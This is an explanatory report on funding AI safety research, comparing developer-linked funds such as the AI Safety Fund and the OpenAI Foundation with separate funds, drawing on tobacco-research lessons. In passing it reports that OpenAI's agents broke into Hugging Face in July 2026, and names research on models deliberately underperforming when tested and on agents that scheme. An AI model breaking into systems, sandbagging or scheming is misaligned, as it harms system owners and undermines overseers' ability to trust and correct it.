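# Who should hold the money for AI safety research: funds tied to AI developers and separate funds

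## What a research fund is and who can control it

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of building systems that do what their designers and users intend. Researchers also look inside models to learn how they arrive at their answers (interpretability), test them for dangerous abilities (evaluations) and design safeguards that should hold even if a model works against its operators (AI control). The field began with philosophers and mathematicians and has since turned to experiments on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *A genealogy of AI safety* is a database of 323 events in the field's history up to June 2026. Foundations and strategy account for 67% of its events before 2014 but 6% of those since 2024, while technical work accounts for about 60%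 of events since 2024.

Developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do much of this research themselves, but even they see reasons for some of it to happen elsewhere. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the company said developers are uniquely placed for work that needs advanced models and large-scale computing, but that outside teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, gave another reason for outside research in an interview reported in TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI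 IPOs* (2026), saying of developers that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves."

A grant-making fund pays other people to do AI safety research. Its staff decide what to support, invite proposals or seek out candidates, ask experts to review the plans, and send the money. A fund is developer-linked if AI developers own, govern or jointly run it, whatever its legal form. One example is the AI Safety Fund, which began inside the developers' trade association. A fund is separate if no developer can appoint or remove its board or staff, even if developers pay into it. The OpenAI Foundation fits neither definition neatly because it is a charity that owns part of a developer, but its wealth and several of its leaders come from OpenAI, so it counts as developer-linked.

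### One grant, from gift to paper

Suppose a university group needs $400,000 over two years to find out whether a language model deliberately does worse when it detects that it is being tested. People can steer the research through a series of decisions, called control points, from the donation to the published paper.

A donor decides how much money to give a fund and may attach a donor condition, a term that limits how the gift can be used or makes later payments conditional. Some donors also have equity exposure, which means their wealth, and possibly their giving, rises and falls with the value of AI companies.

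The gift then needs a legal owner, perhaps a charity or a government department, which can redefine the fund's purpose or close it. Applicants may deal only with an administrator, the organisation that runs calls for proposals, reviews and payments for a fund it may not own. Renaissance Philanthropy does this for OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project. A board oversees the staff, and whoever appoints its members can usually decline to reappoint them.

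The board or the staff choose the topics long before the university group applies. If this year's call covers only interpretability and cyber-defence, a proposal on deliberate underperformance by AI models never reaches a reviewer. Nobody has to reject it, so outsiders will find no record of a refusal.

If the topic fits, the fund chooses its grantees. Donors are most willing at this stage to accept a firewall, a written rule that keeps them out of specified decisions. OpenAI gave this kind of assurance with its gift to the Alignment Project, saying the money would not influence the existing selection process. Many funds do not hold open contests, however. Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of grant-makers, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, leaves most unsolicited proposals unanswered.

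After receiving the award, the group still needs a model to study. It can download an open one or pay for ordinary commercial access. For an unreleased model, or one without its usual safeguards, it needs the developer's consent, which the fund cannot give. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research then spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the incident with two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator. TNW reported that Coefficient had awarded Redwood about $36.6 million the previous November. Although philanthropy paid for the investigator, he still needed OpenAI's permission to enter.

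The next decision is about publication. The grant contract settles who owns the data and whether anyone may read a draft early, ask for cuts or hold it back. The last decision is about renewal, and it comes after the fund and its donor have seen the results. The research group asks the fund for a second grant, and the fund asks its donor for the next tranche, an instalment that donors often release only when the recipient has met a condition.

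### Legal form and actual control

A donor's power to renew or withdraw funding can undermine the independence that a fund's legal documents promise. In an invented example, no developer sits on the board of a charity called the Alder Fund, and its bylaws reserve every grant decision to a committee of professors. But one developer supplies its whole budget of $10 million and decides each December whether to renew. In October, the director has two good proposals and money for one. The first would improve the monitoring software that the donor uses, and the second would measure how often the donor's main product helps people commit fraud. The donor has never asked for anything, but the director has a reason to favor the first proposal, because eleven staff have contracts that end in January, just after the donor's decision.

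Alder is legally a separate fund. In practice, the donor can remove the board, the staff and the committee all at once by not renewing its funding in December, and everyone at Alder knows this. Keeping the donor out of the choice of grantees offers little protection, because the pressure comes from the director's own expectations of what the donor will like.

In a similar case from tobacco research, the cigarette maker Philip Morris International launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in 2017 and pledged nearly a billion dollars to it. The foundation was legally separate, with its own president and bylaws, but all of its money came from the company, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*. Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023), in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs*, followed its work for four years and gathered more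 than 700 documents. The 2018 pledge agreement made funding conditional on a focus on "tobacco harm reduction", which in practice meant products such as e-cigarettes and heated tobacco, and left out broader measures against smoking. The research the foundation funded stayed within that field. In 2020 a revised agreement replaced a promise of freedom from the company's "influence" with a promise of freedom from its "improper influence".

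Legg and colleagues looked for industry tactics that two of them had already catalogued, and they had no comparison group, so the many similarities they report are weaker evidence than the contract itself. One donor condition in the contract fixed the research topics in advance, so the company had no need to interfere with individual studies.

Having several donors weakens this kind of hold, since a fund with five equal backers loses a fifth of its income when one leaves. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, an announcement by the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, links its diverse funding base to "maintaining independence and research integrity". A grantee announcing new money has an incentive to say this, but the arithmetic supports the claim.

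### How much money, and from whom

Nobody publishes a full account of spending on AI safety research outside the developers. The most useful recent estimate of private giving is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which draws on public grant lists, announcements and job postings. *A genealogy of AI safety* itemises government grants up to June 2026. The sums below are totals of the entries in each source.

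| Type of source | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy, ten funders | about $550 million | about $1.5 billion | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Developers' own corporate gifts | no total available | no total available | single announcements, such as OpenAI's $7.5 million |
| Governments | no yearly figure | no yearly figure | about $310 million from five public funders, all years to June 2026, in *A genealogy of AI safety* |

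The figures in the 2026 column are rough estimates. For Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, the compiler doubled the $177 million rise in a running total on Longview's website between the end of 2025 and June. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is a guess based on $130 million in grants so far and a plan to give $1 billion across all its causes. That would be a steep increase from 2024, when the foundation gave about $7.6 million for all purposes, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Some money is also counted twice because funds give to one another.

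The largest entry, $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, is hard to reconcile with Berger's own numbers. He expected total giving of $2 billion in 2026, about half of it for global health charities, which leaves at most $1 billion for AI safety and all of Coefficient's other causes combined. The true philanthropic total is probably lower than the table indicates, though still well above the 2025 total.

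Government funding is harder to estimate. The $310 million covers several years, and more than half of it, $159 million, is attributed to the UK's AI Security Institute and the taskforce it grew out of, so some of it may have paid for the government's own staff. If most of the total dates from 2023 or later, governments have supplied something like $90 million a year. Philanthropy is still the main funder by a wide margin. The genealogy concludes that government overtook philanthropy around 2023, but its count leaves out donors' annual totals and pledges. That count finds about $335 million from all funders between 2024 and mid-2026, less than the $400 million the bulletin lists for Coefficient in 2025 alone.

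Both counts leave out what developers spend on their own safety teams. They also describe a mostly Western field. Independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, partly because of the country's charity rules.

### Criteria for research that takes industry money

Tobacco researchers have argued about industry money for longer than AI researchers have, and have had worse experiences with it. *Criteria for evaluating tobacco control research funding programs* (Cohen, Zeller and colleagues, *Tobacco Control*, 2009) proposes eight criteria for judging a funding programme. The paper grew out of a workshop whose 30 participants ranged from scientists who took tobacco money to people who thought nobody in the field should take it.

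Two of the criteria deal with how a programme picks its projects. Transparency and independence means outsiders can see the deadlines, the committee's membership and the scoring rules, and no reviewer works for the industry. A competitive process means proposals win on scientific merit, since poor science is easy to misuse and personal connections are a bad guide to quality. Both criteria make sense for AI, but the ban on industry reviewers would be a bigger drawback there because so many of the people who understand the newest models work for developers. A fund could let them comment on technical points without letting them score proposals.

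The next criterion covers ownership of data and freedom to publish, and in AI it needs an exception. A paper that explains how to remove a model's safeguards can itself cause harm, and a developer that asks for a few weeks to fix the flaw has a better reason to delay publication than any cigarette company had. It is hard to write an exception that covers dangerous findings but not merely embarrassing ones.

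A research agenda is independent only if nobody with a stake in the outcome, including the industry, sets the questions. Cohen and colleagues observed that critics of the tobacco industry's old research bodies objected that the programmes paid only for projects that would benefit the companies, and mostly did not doubt the integrity of individual scientists. The requirement applies just as much to AI, and developers will find it the hardest to accept because their best argument for involvement is that they know which questions matter.

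The paper recommends a board that has no ties to the sponsor and can act without its approval. It also recommends a written and enforced conflict-of-interest policy that forbids some relationships outright, such as a researcher owning shares in the company whose product she is testing. AI funds could adopt both recommendations almost word for word.

The seventh criterion is that a sponsor should gain little good publicity where that publicity would work against public health. It rests on the tobacco industry's history, which AI developers do not share. A US judge found in 2006 that the tobacco companies had suppressed research and deceived the public, and guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty describe a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. Developers have some interest in safe products, so the fair version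 for AI is only that a company should not be able to cite its grants as a reason to escape regulation. The eighth criterion, feasibility, requires honesty about whether an arrangement has any chance of being set up.

The list does not cover access to the object of study. AI researchers cannot buy an unreleased model the way tobacco researchers can buy cigarettes. Applying the criteria to AI therefore requires a ninth, covering who decides which models grantees may examine and on what terms.

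Cohen and colleagues used their list to assess four arrangements. A levy, which is a payment the law requires from an industry for a stated purpose, could score very well on independence. So could contributions under a court order, but both are hard to bring about. Direct gifts from companies to universities were the easiest to arrange and the least acceptable. Voluntary gifts through an independent third party ranked in between. The paper modelled these on the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from car makers and the US government, usually under five-year agreements that make sudden withdrawal harder. One of the paper's seven authors worked at the institute, a possible conflict of interest, but a later review, *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, also favours independent administration of industry payments.

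A funder can also cite criteria like these to defend itself. The president of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World said that its founding documents embodied the criteria. Cohen disagreed, and in BMJ's *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* (2021) she and six co-authors urged scientists to refuse its money. Most of them disclosed funding from Bloomberg Philanthropies' campaigns against tobacco, so the critics' donor had a cause of its own too. After the foundation changed its leadership and financing, the people who had proposed the criteria tried to apply them again in *PMI-funded foundation for a smoke-free world* (2024), but could not because the foundation had not announced enough about how it would make decisions.

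### Close to the developers, or apart from them

One argument for keeping the money close to developers is that their staff see new kinds of failure before anyone else does. They also know which remedies have already failed internally, and they can warn a reviewer that a proposed experiment concerns a type of model that nobody builds any more. A fund that developers control can offer a grant and model access in one agreement, and the people who commissioned a result can use it in the next model. Such a fund may also start work sooner. Berger noted that state institutes in the US and the UK have struggled to keep staff, and a new body with a new board may need a year to make its first award. Cohen and colleagues recorded the view that even tobacco industry money might be defensible when other money is scarce.

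People who want separation reply that some questions are unwelcome to every developer. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, lists speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches among his priorities. A trade association seems unlikely to pay for research on rules that would slow down all its members. Credibility is an equally important reason for separation. When a study finds a model safe, a regulator has to decide whether to believe it, and she learns little from a favourable finding if the researchers would have lost their next grant for an unfavourable one. This pressure can exist without an order from the funder. Cohen and colleagues point out that a sense of obligation or the hope of future money can shape a research agenda even when a gift comes with no conditions.

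Supporters of developer-tied funds and supporters of separate funds are partly talking about different decisions. Developers' expertise is most useful in choosing topics and providing access to models, while a fund's credibility depends more on who controls appointments, the choice of grantees, publication and renewal. A fund could therefore take developers' advice on topics and access but give them no say in the other decisions. However, a developer that gives researchers access to its models can also withdraw it, so it has something close to the power to decide whether a fund is renewed, even if it has never given that fund money.

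## A fund inside the developers' trade body

An outside nonprofit ran the AI Safety Fund from late 2023 until 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own trade association, took over with the same donors and money. It is the clearest case of one AI safety fund under both kinds of management, but the change came too late and was too messy to settle much about which works better.

### The launch and the first grants

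Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the fund in October 2023, along with the Frontier Model Forum's first executive director, Chris Meserole. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* puts the initial commitment at over $10 million, from the four companies and four philanthropic partners: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Jaan Tallinn. The announcement gives only a combined total, so outsiders cannot tell how much the developers paid. The Packard Foundation intended to contribute but had not yet formally committed its share, according to a footnote in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023).

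Before the fund received any proposals, its founders decided that it would mainly pay for new evaluations and for red teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find out what harm it can do. Earlier that year the companies had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their models, and they presented the fund as part of keeping that promise. Developers therefore helped choose the topics, even though somebody else ran the fund.

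The Meridian Institute, an American nonprofit, was to administer the fund with support from an advisory committee of independent experts, company experts and experienced grant-makers. It was unclear from the launch announcement whether the company experts could score proposals, which the tobacco researchers' criteria would forbid.

Meridian invited researchers to the first round, in 2024, instead of holding an open contest. Twelve recipients shared $4 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). One, the nonprofit SecureBio, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Another, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts to test whether models help people make bacterial weapons.

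The fund would support only research on "deployed versions" of the most advanced models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This rule simplified projects, because grantees rarely needed special access. But it also excluded studies of models that companies had not yet released, which are the studies most likely to delay a product launch. An outside administrator applied the rule, which suited the developers whatever its purpose.

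Meridian opened the second round to all applicants in November 2024. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity, a request for proposals, offered grants of $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year, as did its *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity. The biosecurity request went beyond measurement to include work on making models forget dangerous knowledge and on safeguards that still work when anyone can download and alter the model. In December, the fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents added grants of up to $500,000 for subjects such as identity checks for agents, watermarks for synthetic media and using AI systems to supervise other AI systems.

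All three calls promised that the fund was independent of its funders and that critical views of them would not rule out a proposal. This is only partial protection, since it covers applicants who criticize the funders but does not make research topics critical of them eligible. A professor who had called for OpenAI to close could win money to test how well its models write malicious code, but not to count how often developers break their own safety promises, because the calls accepted only technical research.

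### The Forum's board, members and income

Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Forum began to manage the fund directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* describes the organisation as a business association under US tax law (a 501(c)(6)), funded by fees from its member firms. Each voting member may appoint one director, according to the Forum's tax filing for the year to June 2024, reproduced on the website Siviq. The filing lists four of the five voting board members as independent, but on that form the word mostly means that the organisation does not pay them, so an employee of a developer can qualify.

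By the end of 2025 the board had six members, one each from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of them work in policy or public affairs. For instance, Anthropic's director is its head of global affairs, and OpenAI's is its head of national security policy. The engineers who see new failures first do not sit on the board. The Forum can draw on technical staff through its working groups, but those staff do not have the final say.

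The move also changed which donors had power. Amazon and Meta have seats on the board, though the annual report doesn't list either among the fund's supporters. It does list the four philanthropic donors, which have no seats. None of these organisations had governed Meridian.

To join the Forum, a company must show that it can build or deploy the most advanced models, publish its approach to their risks and support outside safety research. It must also commit to financing the Forum's safety work for at least three years, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*. This commitment gives some protection against a member leaving suddenly, but it is shorter than the Health Effects Institute's five-year agreements and is made to the Forum, not the fund. In July 2026 xAI was the only major developer that had not joined, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

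The Forum's income is small compared with the fund it manages. It took in $2 million in its first financial year, nearly all from membership dues, and $3 million in the next. The second round of grants alone came to more than $5.2 million. Unless dues rise steeply, another round of that size will need new donations, and the most likely donors are the companies on the board.

### Grants before and after the move

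| | First round | Second round | Remaining money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Meridian | Meridian for the calls, the Forum for the awards | the Forum |
| Way in | invitation | open calls, November and December 2024 | no open call on the fund's page |
| Topics | evaluations, red teaming, benchmarks | biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents, synthetic media | "urgent bottlenecks" |
| Models | deployed versions only | deployed versions only, except in biosecurity | no published rule |
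| Awards | $4 million to 12 recipients | over $5.2 million to 11 recipients | at most about $2.8 million |

The Forum made the second-round awards in November 2025 and published them in December. Over 100 groups or individuals had applied, so roughly one proposal in ten succeeded. The grantees listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* include Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme (secretly work against their users); Morgan State University, which is comparing people's performance in cybersecurity work with and without AI tools; and the University of Toronto, which is studying how sanctions regulate groups of AI agents. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights won grants in both rounds. No project title mentions synthetic media, although one of the calls covered it.

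Meridian made some of the decisions behind the list before the new management took over. It wrote the topics and eligibility rules that applicants had to fit, and applications closed in January 2025, five months before it announced its closure. The Forum described the selection only as "a rigorous review process" and did not name the reviewers. If they had finished by June, the Forum may have done little more than pay the grants; otherwise, it could have changed the ranking. An outsider would need the list of rejected proposals to know whether it did.

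The plan for the rest of the money looks more like a change of direction. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, it will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent bottlenecks. The trade association may be commissioning what its members need, but it is equally possible that too little money is left for anything broader. The annual report puts the fund at $12 million, which leaves about $2.8 million after the two rounds, before any running costs. If the total was closer to the $10 million announced at launch, less than $1 million may remain. With so little money, a sensible independent manager might also drop open contests and pick a few small projects.

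Even if topics clearly changed after June 2025, it would be hard to show that the move caused the change. AI systems changed a great deal between the first call and the last grant, and no similar fund stayed with an outside administrator to allow a comparison. The companies also had some influence while Meridian ran the fund, since they had helped to set its original focus. The Forum's control brought no obvious gain in speed, which is one of the advantages that supporters of developer-linked funds expect. Applicants waited about ten months from the January deadline to the awards, though the handover probably caused some of the delay.

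### The argument over closeness

The notice of the transfer on the AI Safety Fund's website presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage, along with its ability to match research spending to "emerging AI safety priorities". The Forum does have this connection, but whether it helps depends on whose priorities guide the spending as a result.

A study that the Forum supports outside the fund shows how closeness to developers can help. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, are paying for a large laboratory trial, described in Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. Novices attempt a multi-step biological procedure, one group with help from a leading AI model and the other with only the internet. Developers need the answer to decide how strong their safeguards should be, and a grant-maker in regular contact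 with them is well placed to know that. Because the findings might be dangerous, the Forum also arranged for an independent board of biosafety and security experts to decide whether and when to publish them. The arrangement also shows that a trade association can give up control over a decision when it wants to.

The virology test is a partial counterexample, because developers did not have to run the fund to benefit from its research. SecureBio built the test with a grant made while Meridian ran the fund, and company safety teams can now use it.

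The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which supports researchers at nonprofits and universities, set out the opposite view in *The case for independent AI safety funding*, soon after the developers announced their own fund. It made four arguments:

- Developers have reasons to prefer safety measures that improve their finances, and to play down serious risks in a competitive market.
- Researchers outside the companies may feel freer to disagree with them or to point out irresponsible behaviour.
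- Companies favour research that suits their strengths, such as tests of large models, and neglect other methods.
- Companies hire established researchers, while universities and nonprofits train new ones.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund was asking for donations, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its third argument is specific enough to check. It criticised the AI Safety Fund for concentrating on red teaming and dangerous abilities, and listed the inner workings of small models, resistance to deliberate attacks, and the theory of alignment as neglected subjects.

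Two of the three still had little chance in the second round. Proposals had to apply directly to frontier models, and the cybersecurity and biosecurity calls linked that term to the Forum's definition, a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. A study of a small model or a purely theoretical project would be unlikely to qualify. These restrictions support the criticism, but they do not show that the fund was better off with Meridian, because Meridian issued those calls.

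The complaint about deliberate attacks has held up less well. In late 2026 the Forum published a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques that get around a model's safeguards. Five of its members praised the scale in the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Developers will work on a subject once it causes them trouble, so the argument for independent money is strongest for research that they have no commercial reason to want, or some reason to fear.

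### A shared fund with an outside manager

In July 2025, the month after Meridian announced its closure, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed using the Forum to raise money without letting developers control how it is spent. The money would pay independent assessors to check particular AI models for danger, rather than fund research. Santeri Koivula was a fellow at the Future of Life Institute and Alejandro Tlaie at SaferAI, both nonprofits concerned with AI risk.

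They worried that an assessor who depends on a company for income will judge it too leniently. They pointed to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and which ignored signs of fraud. Under their plan, the Forum would bring its founding members together to supply the first money, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund. An independent nonprofit would run the new fund, with advice from companies and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and those who worked with a single company would rotate after a set period. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

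Koivula and Tlaie suggested that each company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated the leading companies' capital spending at between $19 billion and $100 billion, which gives:

- $19 billion × 0.0005 = $9.5 million
- $100 billion × 0.0005 = $50 million

They noted that these sums are in the same range as the audit fees of large American companies. Even the smaller sum, from a single company, is more than the total of about $9.2 million that the AI Safety Fund awarded in its two rounds. A fixed percentage also removes the annual negotiation in which a donor can show displeasure by giving less.

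But capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge. A developer that rents its computers usually records the rent as an operating cost, so it might pay very little even if it trains models as large as those of a rival that owns its data centres. A company with other businesses would have to say which buildings and chips count as AI, and it would have an incentive to report a low figure. Because the plan is voluntary, a company that disliked its assessment could also stop paying, which it could not do under a legal levy.

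Koivula and Tlaie cited Meridian's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent for an independent administrator, but by then the arrangement had also shown a weakness. The launch announcement had named no successor to Meridian, and when Meridian closed, control passed to an association that the fund's biggest donors govern. A new fund could guard against this by having its own legal identity and board, or at least a rule that any replacement administrator must also be independent.

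The plan would also reduce developers' influence less in research than in assessment. An assessor starts with a particular model and a set of approved methods, so a developer loses much of its influence when it can no longer choose the assessor. But a research fund must first choose its topics, and if the Forum kept that decision, appointing an independent administrator would reduce the developers' influence much less.

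### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the Forum's founders are now planning another joint body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on AI standards (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Later that month the technology news site The Information reported the body's tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Stan's summary of that story, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). In late September it was still a working group with a list of people who might lead it.

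The idea grew out of a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July. As TechCentral described it, developers would pay for a body that tests advanced models before release, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American brokers under government supervision. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside people from industry, government and open-source projects. The plan then lost its government role. A draft White House order stalled after the heads of Meta and the chip maker Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on a Chinese financial news site. The White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

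It is still unclear who would govern the new body. For its leading posts, the working group has discussed candidates including Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, a science adviser to President Biden. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Neither Stan nor 李 reports who would appoint the board, or whether the plan still includes Hassabis's independent majority. If three developers could replace the board, well-known leaders would not make up for its lack of independence.

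According to 李, the body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should keep their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. 李 does not list research grants among its functions, but the body could still affect where research money goes. Certifying auditors would influence who can earn a living by examining AI models, and its testing standards would create a market for some kinds of evaluation but not for others.

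## Foundations and funds tied to one developer

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it. In March 2026 it announced that it would give away at least $1 billion over the next year, more than 80 times what the AI Safety Fund has ever held, though it pays for disease research and community groups as well as AI safety. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a fund built from 5% of its shares. Each of these bodies depends on the fortunes of a single company, whereas the Frontier Model Forum at least has to balance the interests of several rival companies.

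### How a research charity came to own part of a developer

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that hoped to run on donations, but computing soon cost too much for that. GPT-3, its 2020 language model, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. In 2019 the board created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The board capped what investors and staff could earn and promised anything above the caps to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

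By late 2024 OpenAI wanted ordinary shares instead of shares with capped returns, because many investors had turned it down and others had made their money conditional on a change. Its first plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, pressed OpenAI to leave the nonprofit in control, and it agreed in May 2025. It completed the restructuring in October.

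The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation. The business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, or for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission. The Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It also holds a warrant, which entitles it to significant additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

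In exchange, the Foundation gave up the profits above the caps, all of which would have gone to charity under the old rules if OpenAI had become extremely profitable. Now all shareholders gain in proportion to their holdings. But the Foundation can begin to spend its wealth much sooner. Even Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, acknowledges this benefit.

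### One group of people on two boards

On paper, the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls the company. Its Class N shares give its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell itself. These terms come from a memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI in return for not opposing the restructuring.

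The Foundation also has a safety and security committee that can halt the release of a model. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more data. He was testifying in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and now runs a rival developer.

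Most of the people who run the charity also run the company. The Foundation started with eight directors, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In July 2026 the Foundation added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY. Both joined the company's board as well. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's website profiles both firms as customers.

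In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He once led alignment research at OpenAI and now advises the US government's AI standards centre. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. If nobody has left the Foundation's board, it has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board.

Christiano's appointment is relevant to one of the few conditions that the states placed on the Foundation's own board. Delaware required that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors not sit on the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kolter and Christiano satisfy Delaware's condition. California's version calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter, where NFP means the nonprofit. Read strictly, this could mean that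 someone who was already on both boards in 2025 must give up the company seat. OpenAI's account, in which a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone, fits that reading. Under either reading, the two directors would be a minority on the Foundation's board of eleven.

Suppose a university asks the Foundation for $2 million to compare how often the leading developers break their own safety promises. If the proposal reaches the board, nine of the eleven people voting have a legal duty to one of the companies under study. They may well approve it, but a board with these ties would fail the criteria that Cohen and colleagues proposed for tobacco research, regardless of its decisions.

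The states' main remedy for divided loyalty is training. Directors who sit on both boards must take a yearly course on their duties to each, taught by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Neither agreement gives anyone outside OpenAI a say in who joins the Foundation's board. When the restructuring went through, the news organisation CalMatters asked OpenAI what would protect the Foundation's independence and got no reply (KPBS, 2025).

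The conditions provide more oversight of OpenAI's models than of its charitable giving. They cover model releases, notice of changes in control and a yearly public report by the company on its mission, but include no rules on how the Foundation chooses grantees or how much it gives. Even the oversight of models may be thinly staffed. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any Foundation employee supports the safety committee, whose members are part-time. It also could not establish what the committee knew before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

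The company must give the OpenAI Foundation free access to its research, models and staff where the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission, and the Foundation's board has the final word in a dispute. Other funders can only ask for such access. This term could be very useful to outside researchers, but the memorandum leaves open whether the Foundation may extend its access to grantees, and any arrangement must protect the value of the company's intellectual property. To enforce access in a dispute, the same nine directors would also have to overrule the company they direct.

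### What a 5% rule would require

Most large American foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation doesn't have to because, despite its name, tax law treats it as a public charity. Many public charities qualify by raising money from a wide range of donors, though there are other ways to qualify. OpenAI's nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions in 2024.

Five per cent of $130 billion is $6.5 billion a year. The Foundation's first large round of grants, which went to community groups in December 2025, came to $40.5 million:

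- $40.5 million ÷ $130 billion = 0.03%

The stake has since grown. In its tax filing for 2025, the Foundation valued it at about $167 billion at the end of that year, with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). By September 2026, Not For Private Gain put it at close to $200 billion.

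| Date of valuation | Value of the stake | 5% of it | Grants to compare | Grants as a share of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | $40.5 million, first community round | 0.03% |
| End of 2025 | $167 billion | $8.4 billion | $41 million, all of 2025 | 0.02% |
| September 2026 | about $200 billion | about $10 billion | $1 billion, planned for the year from March 2026 | 0.5% |

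The increase in 2026 is real. The Foundation approved $1 billion in commitments over the eight months to early December and had already paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. But at $1 billion a year, it would need 25 years to fulfil its $25 billion pledge for health and AI resilience, compared with two and a half years at $10 billion a year (5% of $200 billion). The slow pace is odd given OpenAI's own forecasts. Altman has said he expects the company to have a system he would call artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do most valuable human work, by the end of 2026.

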